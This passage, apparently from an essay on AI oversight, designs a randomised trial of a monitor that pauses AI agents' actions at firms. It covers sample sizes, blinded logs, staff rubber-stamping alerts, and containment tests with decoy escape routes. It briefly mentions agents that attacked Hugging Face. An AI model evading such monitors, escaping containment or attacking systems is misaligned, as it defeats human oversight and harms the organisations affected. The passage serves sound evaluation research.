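Here m is the number of deployments per firm, and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a firm, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten deployments per firm and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so each group would need about 3,350 deployments at 335 firms. A large insurer or supplier could plausibly recruit that many.

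To avoid detection bias, every firm would keep the same logs, and outside reviewers would search them all the same way. Someone would first remove any trace of the monitor from the logs, so the reviewers wouldn't know which firms had it.

The analysts would compare the groups as the lottery assigned them, including any firms that later switched the monitor off. If the firms that got the monitor first had clearly fewer incidents, giving firms the monitor would have prevented some of them. If staff approved every paused action without reading it, as the sceptics might expect, the two groups would have similar incident rates, even though every firm in the first group could truthfully say it had a monitor.

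A third group could test whether it matters how firms run the monitor. These firms would also get monthly practice alerts, and the researchers would time the staff's responses. If practice halved the incident rate again, from 1% to 0.5%, the trial would need about 680 firms in each group to detect the difference.

The firms would have to agree in advance to share a short record of every incident, including the time, the action, whether the monitor was on and whether anyone saw an alert. Leaving out opinions about who was at fault might make lawyers less likely to object, though some probably still would.

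Agents at these firms would mostly make small mistakes, so a good result would be a better reason to offer an insurance discount than to trust the same monitor to contain agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. A developer could test containment more directly by randomly assigning monitors to runs of its hardest security tests. An outside evaluator could leave a few fake escape routes in the test network and count how many agents got through one before being stopped.
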